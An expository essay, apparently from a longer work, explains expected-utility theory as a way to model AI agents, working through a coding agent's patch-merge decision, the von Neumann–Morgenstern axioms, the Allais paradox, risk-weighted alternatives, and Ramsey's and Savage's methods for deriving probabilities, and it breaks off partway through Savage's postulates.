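# Expected-utility theory under partial information as a model of AI agents

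## Modelling an AI system as an expected-utility maximiser

Expected-utility theory models choice under uncertainty using a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a probability distribution over those outcomes. The decision-maker prefers the option with the highest average utility, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, traces the idea to gambling. Pascal and Fermat discussed the expected money value of wagers in 1654, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, partly because a given sum matters less to someone who already has plenty. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms (formal conditions on how those preferences relate to one another) chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

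Modelling an AI system as an expected-utility maximiser means finding a utility function and a probability distribution that together yield its choices. The aim is usually to predict what the system will do, since nobody can test it in every situation it will meet. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. An observer can use that description to guess what bears will do as the climate warms, whatever goes on inside the bear. A designer instead starts with a utility function and asks which choices it favours.

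*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) uses a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4), or £3. Expected-utility theory does the same calculation with utilities in place of pounds and, where nobody knows the true chances, the agent's own degrees of belief in place of chances. The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in explaining where the utilities and degrees of belief come from.

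### The patch decision

Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and ships software with little supervision, has a patch for a fault in a running service, but the patch may itself be faulty. Merging it into the live code will fix the service if the patch is sound and break it if the patch is faulty. If the agent holds the patch back, the service stays as it is.

| | Patch sound | Patch faulty |
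|---|---|---|
| Merge | fix works | service breaks |
| Hold | nothing ships | nothing ships |

Assume that the agent ranks "fix works" above "nothing ships" and "nothing ships" above "service breaks". (With any other ranking of "nothing ships", one of the two acts would never do worse than the other, and there would be little to decide.)

Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954) describes a kitchen version of the same problem. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl and risk the whole omelet, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first, which leaves a saucer to wash. Similarly, the coding agent can run a test before deciding. But while breaking the egg into a saucer settles whether it is rotten, the agent's test passes some faulty patches and fails some sound ones.

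### The terms

An *outcome* is whatever the agent's preferences are finally about, described as finely as the model needs. The patch decision has three. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes whose probabilities are given, such as a 90 per cent chance of "fix works" and a 10 per cent chance of "service breaks". (Those figures only illustrate the term; the example so far fixes no probabilities.)

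A *state* is a way the world might be that settles what each available act leads to, and an *act* is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. The act of merging is the top row of the table. Here "faulty" means faulty enough to break the service. To allow for faults that don't break it, the modeller of the coding agent can split "patch faulty" into "faulty and harmful" and "faulty but harmless". Savage does the same for a cook who may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, splitting each state in two according to whether it does.

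A *preference relation* is the agent's ranking of options. Many philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better than another. For AI systems it is more useful to follow Bales and treat it as a disposition to choose. On this reading, the agent prefers merging to holding if it would merge when those were the only options. A language model's statements about its preferences are then further evidence about the disposition, and possibly poor evidence. Savage also wanted choices to settle preferences in principle, without appeal to introspection. He saw a difficulty with indifference, because an agent that has to choose will pick an option even when it does not care which. He suggested adding a tiny bonus to one option, which should tip the choice if the agent was indifferent. He admitted that this begs the question a little, since the tester must already know what counts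 as a small bonus for that agent.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that their expected value reproduces the agent's preferences. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum, over all states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a(s)).$$

Here $a(s)$ is the outcome of act $a$ in state $s$. For a lottery, we sum directly over outcomes, weighting each by its given probability. Utility in this sense need not involve pleasure or money, so a high utility for "fix works" does not imply that the system enjoys working software.

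The test requires a few more words. An *observation* is a piece of evidence that reaches the agent, here a pass or a fail. A *history* is the sequence of observations and actions up to a given time, and a *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does after each history. Savage proposed to treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, made once, with every contingency provided for. That turns the patch decision with a test back into a table, provided the states also record what the test would show:

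| | Sound, would pass | Sound, would fail | Faulty, would pass | Faulty, would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge without testing | fix works | fix works | service breaks | service breaks |
| Hold without testing | nothing ships | nothing ships | nothing ships | nothing ships |
| Test, merge only on a pass | fix works | nothing ships | service breaks | nothing ships |

The table leaves out the perverse policy of merging only when the test reports a fault, and policies that run the test and ignore the result. It also assumes that running the test has no drawbacks. A modeller who cares about the delay can include it in the outcomes, as Savage did with the saucer. The best row depends on how likely a fault is, how often the test is wrong, and how bad a broken service is compared with shipping nothing.

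Savage knew that his device does not scale. He wrote that planning even a picnic or a game of chess completely in advance is beyond human power. The coding agent would have the same problem with only ten pass-or-fail tests. The tests can produce 1,024 patterns of results, and a complete rule must assign "merge" or "hold" to each pattern, so there are $2^{1024}$ rules to compare. In practice, people apply the principle to a small part of the world, and Savage could give no general criterion for choosing that part.

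### Three claims about the same agent

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean that the agent computes expected utilities, that it behaves as if it did, or that it ought to. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

On the built-in reading, the system contains a utility function and a probability function, calculates the expected utility of each act, and chooses the act with the highest. An engineer could build the coding agent this way, with a program that asks a language model how likely the patch is to be faulty, combines that probability with stored utilities, and merges the patch if merging has the higher expected utility. Anyone could check whether the agent works this way by reading its program, but a language model that acts directly has no such program to read. Its developers may well have trained it with a reward function, which gives its actions a numerical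 score. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cautions against treating that score as the agent's utility function, because a trained agent often does not pursue the score it was trained on, especially in conditions unlike those of training.

The as-if reading is weaker. It claims only that some utility function and some probabilities reproduce the system's choices, whatever its internal structure. Bales discusses only this claim because, he points out, whether the system also performs the calculation makes no difference to predicting its behaviour. That seems right if the modeller has the correct utilities and probabilities. Usually, though, the modeller has a finite record of behaviour, which several different models may fit. Suppose the coding agent holds a patch. The patch may have looked likely to be faulty, or the agent may give a broken service such a low utility that it would have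 held almost any patch. Levine states the general result that, without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot determine both an agent's goal and its model of the world.

An observer who knows an AI system's goal still cannot always predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that picks one of two treatments to maximise a known score, which is either 0 or 1 for each patient. They give two models of how treatment, blood pressure and score are connected. Both models imply the same data in the environment where the system was observed, and in both the second treatment does better there, with an average score of 0.6 against 0.4. The system then moves to patients whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at one value. Under one model, the second treatment now averages 0.8 and the first 0.2, but under the other, the first averages 0.8 and the second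 0.4. An observer who has seen only the original patients cannot tell which model the system's choices follow, and so cannot predict which treatment it will choose for the new ones. Bellot and colleagues also derive conditions under which observed behaviour lets an observer rule out particular decisions in a new environment. These results assume a competent system that chooses optimally by its own model, which makes the observer's task easier.

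An as-if model can also fail by fitting every possible behaviour. A modeller who can choose any utility function after seeing what the agent did can assign utility 1 to that behaviour and 0 to every alternative. Bales concludes that the as-if claim yields no predictions unless the modeller constrains both the utilities and the probabilities.

The normative reading treats expected utility as a standard for choosing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* contrasts this with the descriptive use common in classical economics, where the theory is meant to describe how people actually decide. An agent can meet the normative standard without calculating expected utilities. Thoma notes that a simple heuristic might serve an agent better than explicit calculation if the agent is bad at calculating. For example, a coding agent that follows the rule "merge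 only on a pass" may be choosing as the theory says it should.

This "ought" applies to means, not ends. Levine remarks that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. By the standard of expected utility, a coding agent that ranked "service breaks" highest ought to merge the patches most likely to be faulty, even though its owners would call that a disaster.

What it means to fall short of the standard depends on what we take utilities to be. Thoma distinguishes realists, for whom utility is a real quantity such as strength of desire, from constructivists, for whom it is only a convenient way of representing preferences. A realist can say that an agent has utilities but failed to maximise them. For a constructivist, an agent whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise, so the criticism must be that its preferences are incoherent. Neither view settles whether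 training will push capable AI systems towards coherent preferences.

### What the agent knows

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given. Economists call this choice under risk. The coding agent would face such a choice if its operator gave it reliable information that one patch in ten from this source is faulty. Thoma observes that the theorem works equally well with degrees of belief as with objective frequencies, provided the modeller already has them as exact numbers.

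More often the agent must supply the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they apply to the day of the climb. A coding agent with records of a thousand earlier patches is in much the same position, because the current patch may touch code that none of the others did. A *subjective probability* represents the agent's own degree of belief. Savage showed how to derive such probabilities, along with utilities, from preferences among acts, if those preferences satisfy his axioms.

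In other problems the agent acts repeatedly on a world whose state it cannot see. The standard model is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In Levine's version, the world is in a hidden state at each step. The agent receives a noisy observation of that state and chooses an action. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden state, and revises it as observations come in. It does this with a world-model, its account of which states produce which observations and of what its actions do. If the world-model is wrong, the agent can act badly even when its goal is good and it updates its belief correctly. For example, a delivery drone whose map labels a motorway as the customer's address will leave the order on the motorway.

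The patch decision with a test is about the smallest problem of this kind. The hidden state is whether the patch is sound, which doesn't change while the test runs. The agent receives one observation before it must merge or hold.

An agent has *partial information* when it is not given the relevant probabilities, cannot see the full state, or both. These are separate problems. If the operator supplies the fault rate and the test's error rates, the agent has every probability it needs but still cannot see the patch's condition. If the agent has no test and no relevant records, it must supply a probability itself, and no observation will correct it. In a harder case, called *ambiguity*, the evidence does not narrow the agent's uncertainty to one probability distribution. The terms "risk", "uncertainty" and "ambiguity" have overlapping uses in the literature, so it is safer to check which probabilities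 a particular model assumes and what its agent observes.

Someone modelling the coding agent can start by measuring its utilities, since its choices among lotteries with given probabilities are enough to determine them. The next step is to model the probabilities the agent must supply for itself, and then how observations affect those probabilities and the agent's choice of policy. The modeller must then check whether the three outcomes in the table are the right ones, since an agent that also cares about delay, or about how it got its result, needs a different list. The modeller can then consider cases where the assumptions fail because the agent has no single probability distribution, does not understand its environment, has too little computing power for the calculations, or has preferences that violate the axioms. Finally, the model has to be tested against the recorded choices of real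 systems.

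## Deriving a utility function when the probabilities are known

If the coding agent accepts the stated probabilities and its preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, its choices among lotteries determine its utilities, apart from an arbitrary zero and unit. The proof also shows how to measure these utilities.

### How the theorem took its present form

Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical utilities for game theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they valued a randomised strategy by its expected utility. Mongin notes in *Expected Utility Theory* (1997) that this was mathematically convenient. The second edition (1947) added an appendix deriving expected utility from axioms.

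The appendix never states the independence axiom, the subject of most later disputes. Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that the axiom is implicit because von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of equally good lotteries, not individual lotteries. Mixing classes makes sense only if swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes the value of the mixture, which is already a form of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to adding masses, where swapping an object for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. But nobody had shown that preferences behave this way, as experiments had for masses.

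Norman Dalkey noticed the hidden assumption in 1949. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud explained in print in 1952 how the original theory had contained it. (Paul Samuelson often gets the credit, although he said that he first heard of it from Marschak.)

In 1953 Israel Herstein and John Milnor generalised the theorem from lotteries to any "mixture set", meaning a set whose elements can be combined in given proportions according to a few rules that ordinary probabilities obey. They also needed independence only for half-and-half mixtures. If the agent is indifferent between $x$ and $z$, it must be indifferent between an even mixture of $x$ with $y$ and an even mixture of $z$ with $y$. This condition and their ordering and continuity axioms are enough to prove the whole theorem.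 Qin and Shubik (2015) restate the result in *A note on uncertainty and perception concerning measurable utility*.

### The four axioms

The notation $L \succsim M$ means that the agent prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ or is indifferent between them, $L \succ M$ means that it strictly prefers $L$, and $L \sim M$ means that it is indifferent. The mixture $pL + (1-p)N$ gives lottery $L$ with probability $p$ and lottery $N$ otherwise. An outcome counts as a lottery that yields that outcome for certain.

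**Completeness.** For any $L$ and $M$, either $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$. This rules out gaps, which are pairs of options where the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the axiom holds automatically if a preference is a disposition to choose and the agent has to choose. An agent that can defer to its operator may still have gaps, and forcing it to choose would hide them.

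**Transitivity.** If $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$. This forbids cycles, such as preferring merging to holding, holding to testing, and testing to merging. A cycle could arise if the agent judged each pair of options on a different feature, like a car buyer who compares one pair of cars on speed, another on safety and a third on looks. A cycle could expose the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that it finds acceptable but that ends in a sure loss.

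If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough to rank them and assign numbers that match the ranking. But the ranking alone does not determine choices under risk. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to merge a patch that has an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If "fix works" gets 1 and "service breaks" gets 0, merging has an expected utility of 0.8. "Nothing ships" could get 0.1 or 0.9 without changing the ranking, but merging has the higher expected utility only if it gets 0.1.

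**Continuity.** If $L \succsim M \succsim N$, there is a probability $p$ between 0 and 1 (inclusive) such that $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$. This rules out treating an outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. A coding agent violates continuity if it would rather ship nothing than accept any nonzero chance of breaking the service. Some developers might want that agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers people who say they would never risk death for $10. The same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note, despite the small risk of being killed by a car.

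**Independence.** For any $L$, $M$ and $N$, and any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$L \succsim M \quad\text{if and only if}\quad pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N.$$

Under the independence axiom, a part shared by two lotteries cannot change how the agent ranks them. Suppose a coin toss determines whether all releases are frozen, and in a freeze nothing ships whatever the agent decides. If the agent prefers merging to holding when there is no coin toss, it must also prefer "merge unless there is a freeze" to "hold unless there is a freeze".

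Samuelson came to accept independence because the outcomes of a lottery are mutually exclusive. A left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, but a lottery for one shoe or the other never gives both, so neither can make the other more valuable.

### The proof

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$. By completeness and transitivity, the agent can rank them. Let $b$ be a best outcome and $w$ a worst one. If the agent is indifferent between $b$ and $w$, it is indifferent among all the outcomes and, by independence, among all lotteries over them, so a constant utility function represents its preferences. Otherwise $b \succ w$, and the proof has four steps.

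*Match each outcome with a lottery.* By continuity, for each $x_i$ there is a probability $u_i$ such that

$$x_i \sim u_i\,b + (1-u_i)\,w.$$

Let $u(x_i) = u_i$. This makes $u(b) = 1$ and $u(w) = 0$.

Let $L$ be a lottery that gives each $x_i$ with probability $p_i$. Then $L$ is $p_1x_1 + (1-p_1)R$, where $R$ is the lottery over the remaining outcomes. By independence, replacing $x_1$ with its matching lottery gives a lottery that the agent finds as good as $L$. Doing the same for every other outcome leaves a lottery whose prizes are all lotteries between $b$ and $w$.

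*Reduce the compound lottery.* However its stages turn out, the new lottery ends in $b$ or $w$. The total probability of $b$ is

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i),$$

so the agent is indifferent between $L$ and a single lottery that gives $b$ with probability $U(L)$ and $w$ otherwise. This step assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not about the number of stages. For example, it must treat an even chance of holding or of entering a lottery with a 90 per cent chance of "fix works" as a 45 per cent chance of "fix works", a 5 per cent chance of "service breaks" and a 50 per cent chance of "nothing ships". The usual mathematics builds this assumption in by treating both descriptions as the same lottery. Mongin notes that researchers now blame it for some violations of expected utility.

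Every lottery now corresponds to some chance of $b$, with $w$ otherwise, so it remains to show that the agent prefers the larger chance. Suppose one lottery gives $b$ with probability $p$ and a second gives it with a smaller probability $q$. The two lotteries share a probability $q$ of $b$ and a probability $1-p$ of $w$. They differ only in the remaining probability, $p-q$, which goes to $b$ in the first and to $w$ in the second. Since $b \succ w$, independence implies that the agent prefers the first. Therefore $L \succsim M$ exactly when $U(L) \geq U(M)$, and $U$ is the expected value of $u$.

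The last step needs both directions of the "if and only if". Suppose an agent cares only whether "fix works" has some chance of happening, so it finds a 1 per cent chance as good as certainty. If the only outcomes are "fix works" and "service breaks", this agent satisfies the first three axioms and a one-way version of independence, in which $L \succsim M$ implies the same ranking of the mixtures, but no expected utility fits its choices. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, from a computer science course, lists substitution and monotonicity (the principle that a larger chance of the better prize is better) as separate conditions, though the two-way axiom implies both.

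Conversely, any agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function satisfies all four axioms. Anyone who rejects expected utility for choices under risk must reject at least one of the axioms or the assumption about compound lotteries.

### Measuring the utilities in the patch decision

For the coding agent, "fix works" is best and "service breaks" is worst, so they get utilities of 1 and 0. To find the utility of "nothing ships", the operator offers the agent a choice between holding and a lottery that gives "fix works" with probability $p$ and "service breaks" otherwise, and varies $p$ until the agent is indifferent.

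Suppose the agent holds at 50 per cent, gambles at 75, holds at 62.5, holds at 68.75 and gambles at 71.875. These five answers place the utility of "nothing ships" between about 0.69 and 0.72, and each further question can halve the interval. If the agent is indifferent at 70 per cent, "nothing ships" has a utility of 0.7.

That number is also a threshold, since the agent should merge whenever the patch has more than a 70 per cent chance of being sound. It should merge if one patch in ten is faulty, which gives merging an expected utility of 0.9, but hold if one in three is faulty, which lowers the expected utility to about 0.67.

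Testing whether the agent satisfies the axioms takes more than one indifference point, because almost any agent that switches at some probability will have one. Further lotteries can provide the test. An even chance of "fix works" or "nothing ships" has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$, so the agent should be indifferent between that lottery and an 85 per cent chance of "fix works" with "service breaks" otherwise. If it isn't, the utility of 0.7 for "nothing ships" won't reliably predict its other choices.

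The agent must also believe the probabilities it is told. Similarly, Mongin argues that human subjects' choices are evidence about the theory only if the subjects understand probability, have adequate incentives and answer consistently across questions. Attempts to estimate people's utilities numerically also revealed a new anomaly, the "utility evaluation effect".

### What the numbers mean

Another modeller could give "fix works" 100 and "service breaks" −100. "Nothing ships" would then get 40, which is 70 per cent of the way up the new scale. In general, if $u$ represents the agent's preferences, so does $v = au + c$ for any constant $c$ and any positive $a$. No other function does so by its expected value. Since the agent is indifferent between $x$ and its matching lottery, any such $v$ must satisfy

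$$v(x) = u(x)\,v(b) + (1-u(x))\,v(w) = v(w) + [v(b)-v(w)]\,u(x),$$

which has the form $au + c$. Mathematicians call this uniqueness up to positive affine transformation. The zero, the unit and the sign of a utility therefore mean nothing by themselves, while ratios of differences do carry information. The gap between "fix works" and "nothing ships" is three-sevenths of the gap between "nothing ships" and "service breaks" on both scales.

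The four axioms concern only which lottery the agent prefers, not how strongly, so the utilities don't show that the agent cares more about avoiding a broken service than about getting a working fix. Comparing strengths of preference takes a further axiom and produces a second scale, which need not match the one from lotteries. William Baumol called the lottery scale "cardinal utility which is ordinal", as quoted in the HET Website's *The Early Debates*. Some prominent economists of the 1950s, perhaps including von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves, did read utilities as strengths of preference, but Mongin reports that most participants in the debate came to reject that reading.

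John Harsanyi disagreed, and his work connecting expected utility with utilitarianism depends on treating lottery utilities as true strengths of preference. Qin and Shubik try to link the two scales using axioms for strength of preference that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1975. But their proof assumes that the strength scale respects probability mixtures, which Shapley's axioms do not require. For example, strength of preference could follow differences between the cubes of the lottery utilities and still satisfy the axioms. The cube of 0.7 is 0.343, so the step from "service breaks" to "nothing ships" would become the smaller one, at 0.343 against 0.657, but the agent's choices among lotteries would be the same.

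For the same reason, the numbers do not measure welfare, and we cannot compare them between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with identical preferences over three holidays and over lotteries between them. For one person the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. If coding agents care about anything, two that both assign a utility of 0.7 to "nothing ships" could differ as much in how much the outcomes matter to them. Adding their utilities, for example to decide which agent should get its way, requires a further assumption about how their scales compare.

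### Risk attitude

Bernoulli used utility to explain why people pay little for a gamble with an infinite expected value. In the usual version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives $2^n$ guilders if that happens on toss $n$. Each possible value of $n$ adds one guilder to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Bernoulli proposed that utility grows with the logarithm of money. The expected utility is then

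$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{\log 2^n}{2^n} = \log 4,$$

which makes the gamble worth four guilders (ignoring whatever money the player already has).

The logarithm is a *concave* function, meaning that each extra guilder adds less utility than the one before. An agent with a concave utility function is risk-averse, because it prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. With a straight-line function it is indifferent between them, and with a convex function it prefers the gamble.

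A utility function can be curved only if outcomes are measured on a numerical scale, and the three outcomes of the patch decision are not. Suppose the service will run for all of the next 100 hours if the patch works, for 49 of them if the agent holds the patch, and for none if the patch breaks the service. An agent whose utility is linear in hours would be indifferent between holding and merging at a 49 per cent chance that the patch works. The coding agent requires a 70 per cent chance. The square-root function $u(h) = \sqrt{h/100}$ fits, since it gives 49 hours a utility of 0.7.

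The square root may mean that extra hours matter less and less to the agent, or that the agent values every hour equally but dislikes gambling. Mongin stresses that these are different properties and that expected-utility theory represents both with a single curve.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked expected utility at a conference in Paris in 1952 and published his counterexample the following year. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the original lotteries. The table restates them as draws from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

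| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Most of the people Allais questioned chose A over B, and D over C. Let $u(0) = 0$, $u(500) = 1$ and $u(100) = v$. Choosing A over B requires

$$v > 0.10 + 0.89v, \quad\text{so}\quad v > \tfrac{10}{11}.$$

Choosing D over C requires

$$0.10 > 0.11v, \quad\text{so}\quad v < \tfrac{10}{11}.$$

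No utility function satisfies both conditions, however risk-averse the person is.

To see which axiom fails, let E be a lottery that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. A gives an 11 per cent chance of 100, and B gives an 11 per cent chance of E. Both pay 100 in the remaining 89 per cent of cases. C and D replace that 100 with nothing but otherwise match A and B respectively. By independence, the shared part should not matter, so both choices depend only on whether the person prefers 100 or E. Choosing A implies a preference for 100, while choosing D implies a preference for E. Mongin points out that the argument also uses the reduction of compound lotteries, since it treats B as an 11 per cent chance of entering E. A defender of independence could say that reduction is the axiom that fails.

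Fishburn and Wakker give another pattern that Allais described. Many people prefer $100 million for certain to a 98 per cent chance of $500 million, yet prefer a 0.98 per cent chance of $500 million to a 1 per cent chance of $100 million. Each gamble in the second pair is a 1 per cent chance of getting the corresponding option in the first, so these preferences also violate independence.

Decision theorists now mostly use Allais's choices as evidence about how people behave, but Mongin argues that Allais meant them as a case against expected utility as a standard of rationality. Allais thought that a prudent person who understood probability could have good reasons to choose A and D. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing, having given up a certain fortune. Someone choosing between C and D will probably get nothing either way, and may reasonably take a slightly larger risk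 for a much larger prize.

### Replies

John Broome replies by redescribing the outcomes. If getting nothing is worse after passing up a certain 100 million, then ticket 1 in lottery B does not give the same outcome as ticket 1 in lottery D. B and D then no longer differ only in the part that independence tells us to ignore, so a person can choose A and D without violating independence. This is plausible if the person really would feel regret or care about the added risk. But if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, any behaviour can be made to fit the theory, as it can when utilities are chosen after the fact.

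Savage called the pattern a mistake. He admitted that he had made the same choices when he first saw the problem, but he changed his mind after laying out the lotteries ticket by ticket, which made it easy to see that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. Samuelson's argument about exclusive outcomes supports him, since nobody can draw two tickets. A defender of Allais can answer that the tickets together determine how risky a lottery is, and that a person may care about this risk even though only one ticket will be drawn. In the 1970s some of Allais's followers ran experiments to find out why people chose as they did, and Mongin recommends reviving the method. Who is right makes little difference for predicting an AI system, because if the system reliably makes the mistake, a model of it has to include the mistake.

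Lara Buchak instead weakens the axiom. Her theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, keeps the utility of each outcome fixed and adds a *risk function* $r$, which represents how willing the agent is to trade chances of something good for risks of something bad. With outcomes ordered from worst, $x_1$, to best, $x_n$, the risk-weighted expected utility of a lottery is

$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(x_i \text{ or better})\big)\,[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})].$$

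The agent starts from the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, uncertain improvements count for less, and the agent is cautious even when its utility function is linear.

This gives a second model of the coding agent, in which utility is linear in hours and $r(p) = p^2$. On the linear scale, "nothing ships" has a utility of 0.49. A 70 per cent chance of "fix works", with "service breaks" otherwise, has a value of $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the agent is indifferent between the two, as in the square-root model.

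The two models predict different choices in a version of Allais's problem. The agent first chooses between "nothing ships" for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of "fix works", an 89 per cent chance of "nothing ships" and a 1 per cent chance of "service breaks". In the square-root model, the lottery is worth 0.723 and the certain outcome 0.7, so the agent takes the lottery. In the risk-weighted model, the lottery is worth about 0.485 and the certain outcome 0.49, so the agent takes the certain outcome. The agent then chooses between an 11 per cent chance of "nothing ships" and a 10 per cent chance of "fix works", where both options otherwise lead to "service breaks". In both models, the agent chooses the chance of "fix works". The risk-weighted agent therefore shows Allais's pattern.

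Economists had developed a formula of the same kind, called rank-dependent utility, for choices with given probabilities. Mongin explains why it weights the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory instead weighted each outcome's probability separately, and a theory of that form can favour a plainly worse option. If the agent squared each probability separately, an even chance of "fix works" or "nothing ships" would be worth $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.49$, or about 0.37. The agent would then prefer "nothing ships" for certain, at 0.49, although the lottery can only turn out as well or better. Buchak's formula values the lottery at about 0.62.

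Other theories also give up independence. In Mark Machina's theory, the utility function varies smoothly from one lottery to another, so expected utility holds only approximately, among similar lotteries. In Bottomley and Williamson's 2024 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, an agent's attitude to risk depends on how much utility is at stake.

All these theories are harder to fit than expected utility. With three outcomes, fitting expected utility means finding one number, while Buchak's theory also requires finding a whole function, $r(p)$. If $r(p)$ is a power of $p$, we can't infer the power from choices between lotteries that each offer a single prize, with "service breaks" otherwise. The even chance of "fix works" or "nothing ships" is more useful because the models value it differently. It is as good as an 85 per cent chance of "fix works", with "service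 breaks" otherwise, under the square-root model, and about a 79 per cent chance under the risk-weighted model.

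## Deriving probabilities from choices when none are given

When no one can tell the coding agent the probability of a fault, an observer has to infer both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its choices. Most later work builds on three methods for doing this, one by Frank Ramsey, one by Leonard Savage, and one by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey published his method for deriving probabilities from choices in *Truth and Probability* (1926). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) reconstructs it step by step. The traditional way to measure a belief was to offer someone bets and note the worst odds they would take. Ramsey thought this was basically sound but distorted by money, since a person's willingness to bet depends on the size of the stakes as well as on the belief. Some people also enjoy or dislike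 betting itself.

Ramsey therefore wanted to measure stakes in utility. This seems circular, because measuring utilities seems to require known probabilities. He avoided the problem by using only the agent's choices to find one proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. The proposition must be *ethically neutral*, meaning that its truth doesn't matter to the agent in itself. "The coin lands heads" usually qualifies. If the agent prefers $a$ to $b$ but doesn't care whether it gets $a$ on heads and $b$ on tails or the other way round, it treats heads and tails as equally likely.

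The coin can then compare differences in utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between "$a$ on heads, $d$ on tails" and "$b$ on heads, $c$ on tails". The two bets have equal expected utility, so $u(a)-u(b)=u(c)-u(d)$. With some further axioms, comparisons of this kind fix the whole utility scale apart from its zero and unit. To measure belief in any other proposition $p$, we look for an outcome $a$ that the agent finds exactly as good as getting $b$ if $p$ is true and $c$ if it is false. Then

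$$P(p)=\frac{u(a)-u(c)}{u(b)-u(c)}.$$

Merging a patch is a bet of this form, where $b$ is "fix works" and $c$ is "service breaks". If the agent were indifferent between merging and a partial fix with a utility of 0.6, its degree of belief that the patch is sound would be 0.6.

The formula makes sense only if every suitable choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ gives the same probability, and Ramsey made that an axiom. Gaifman and Liu object that this amounts to assuming the expected-utility rule. That is a serious weakness in a foundation for the theory, but it matters less to someone measuring an actual agent, who can repeat the measurement with different outcomes and see whether the answers agree.

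### Seven postulates

Savage wanted to derive the expected-utility rule from conditions on preference that people would accept on their own merits. His agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that nobody could carry out. These assignments include the *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. The agent prefers one outcome to another if it prefers the constant act that gives the first to the constant act that gives the second. An *event* is a set of states, such as the states where the patch is sound.

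The first postulate, P1, is that preferences among acts are complete and transitive.

P2 is the *sure-thing principle*. Savage introduces it with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats were. He should therefore buy without waiting for the result. To state the postulate itself, let $f_E h$ be the act that agrees with $f$ if event $E$ occurs and with $h$ if it doesn't. For any acts $f$, $g$, $h$ and $h'$,

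$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \quad\text{if and only if}\quad f_E h' \succsim g_E h'.$$

If two acts have the same results outside $E$, the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on what those results are. For example, let $E$ be the event that the test passes. "Hold without testing" and "test, merge only on a pass" both ship nothing when the test fails, so the agent's ranking of them can depend only on what happens when it passes. This is the independence axiom without the probabilities, and Allais's choices violate it for the same reason they violate independence.

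P3 is that learning which event has occurred never changes the ranking of outcomes. Savage considers an apparent counterexample. Someone going on a picnic would rather buy a bathing suit than a tennis racket, but not if the picnic turns out to be away from water. He replies that it is a mistake to count owning a bathing suit as an outcome, because the outcomes are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket.

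P4 requires that if the agent would rather stake a dollar on the brown egg being good than on the white one, it would make the same choice for a penny. P5 requires only that the agent prefers at least one option to another.

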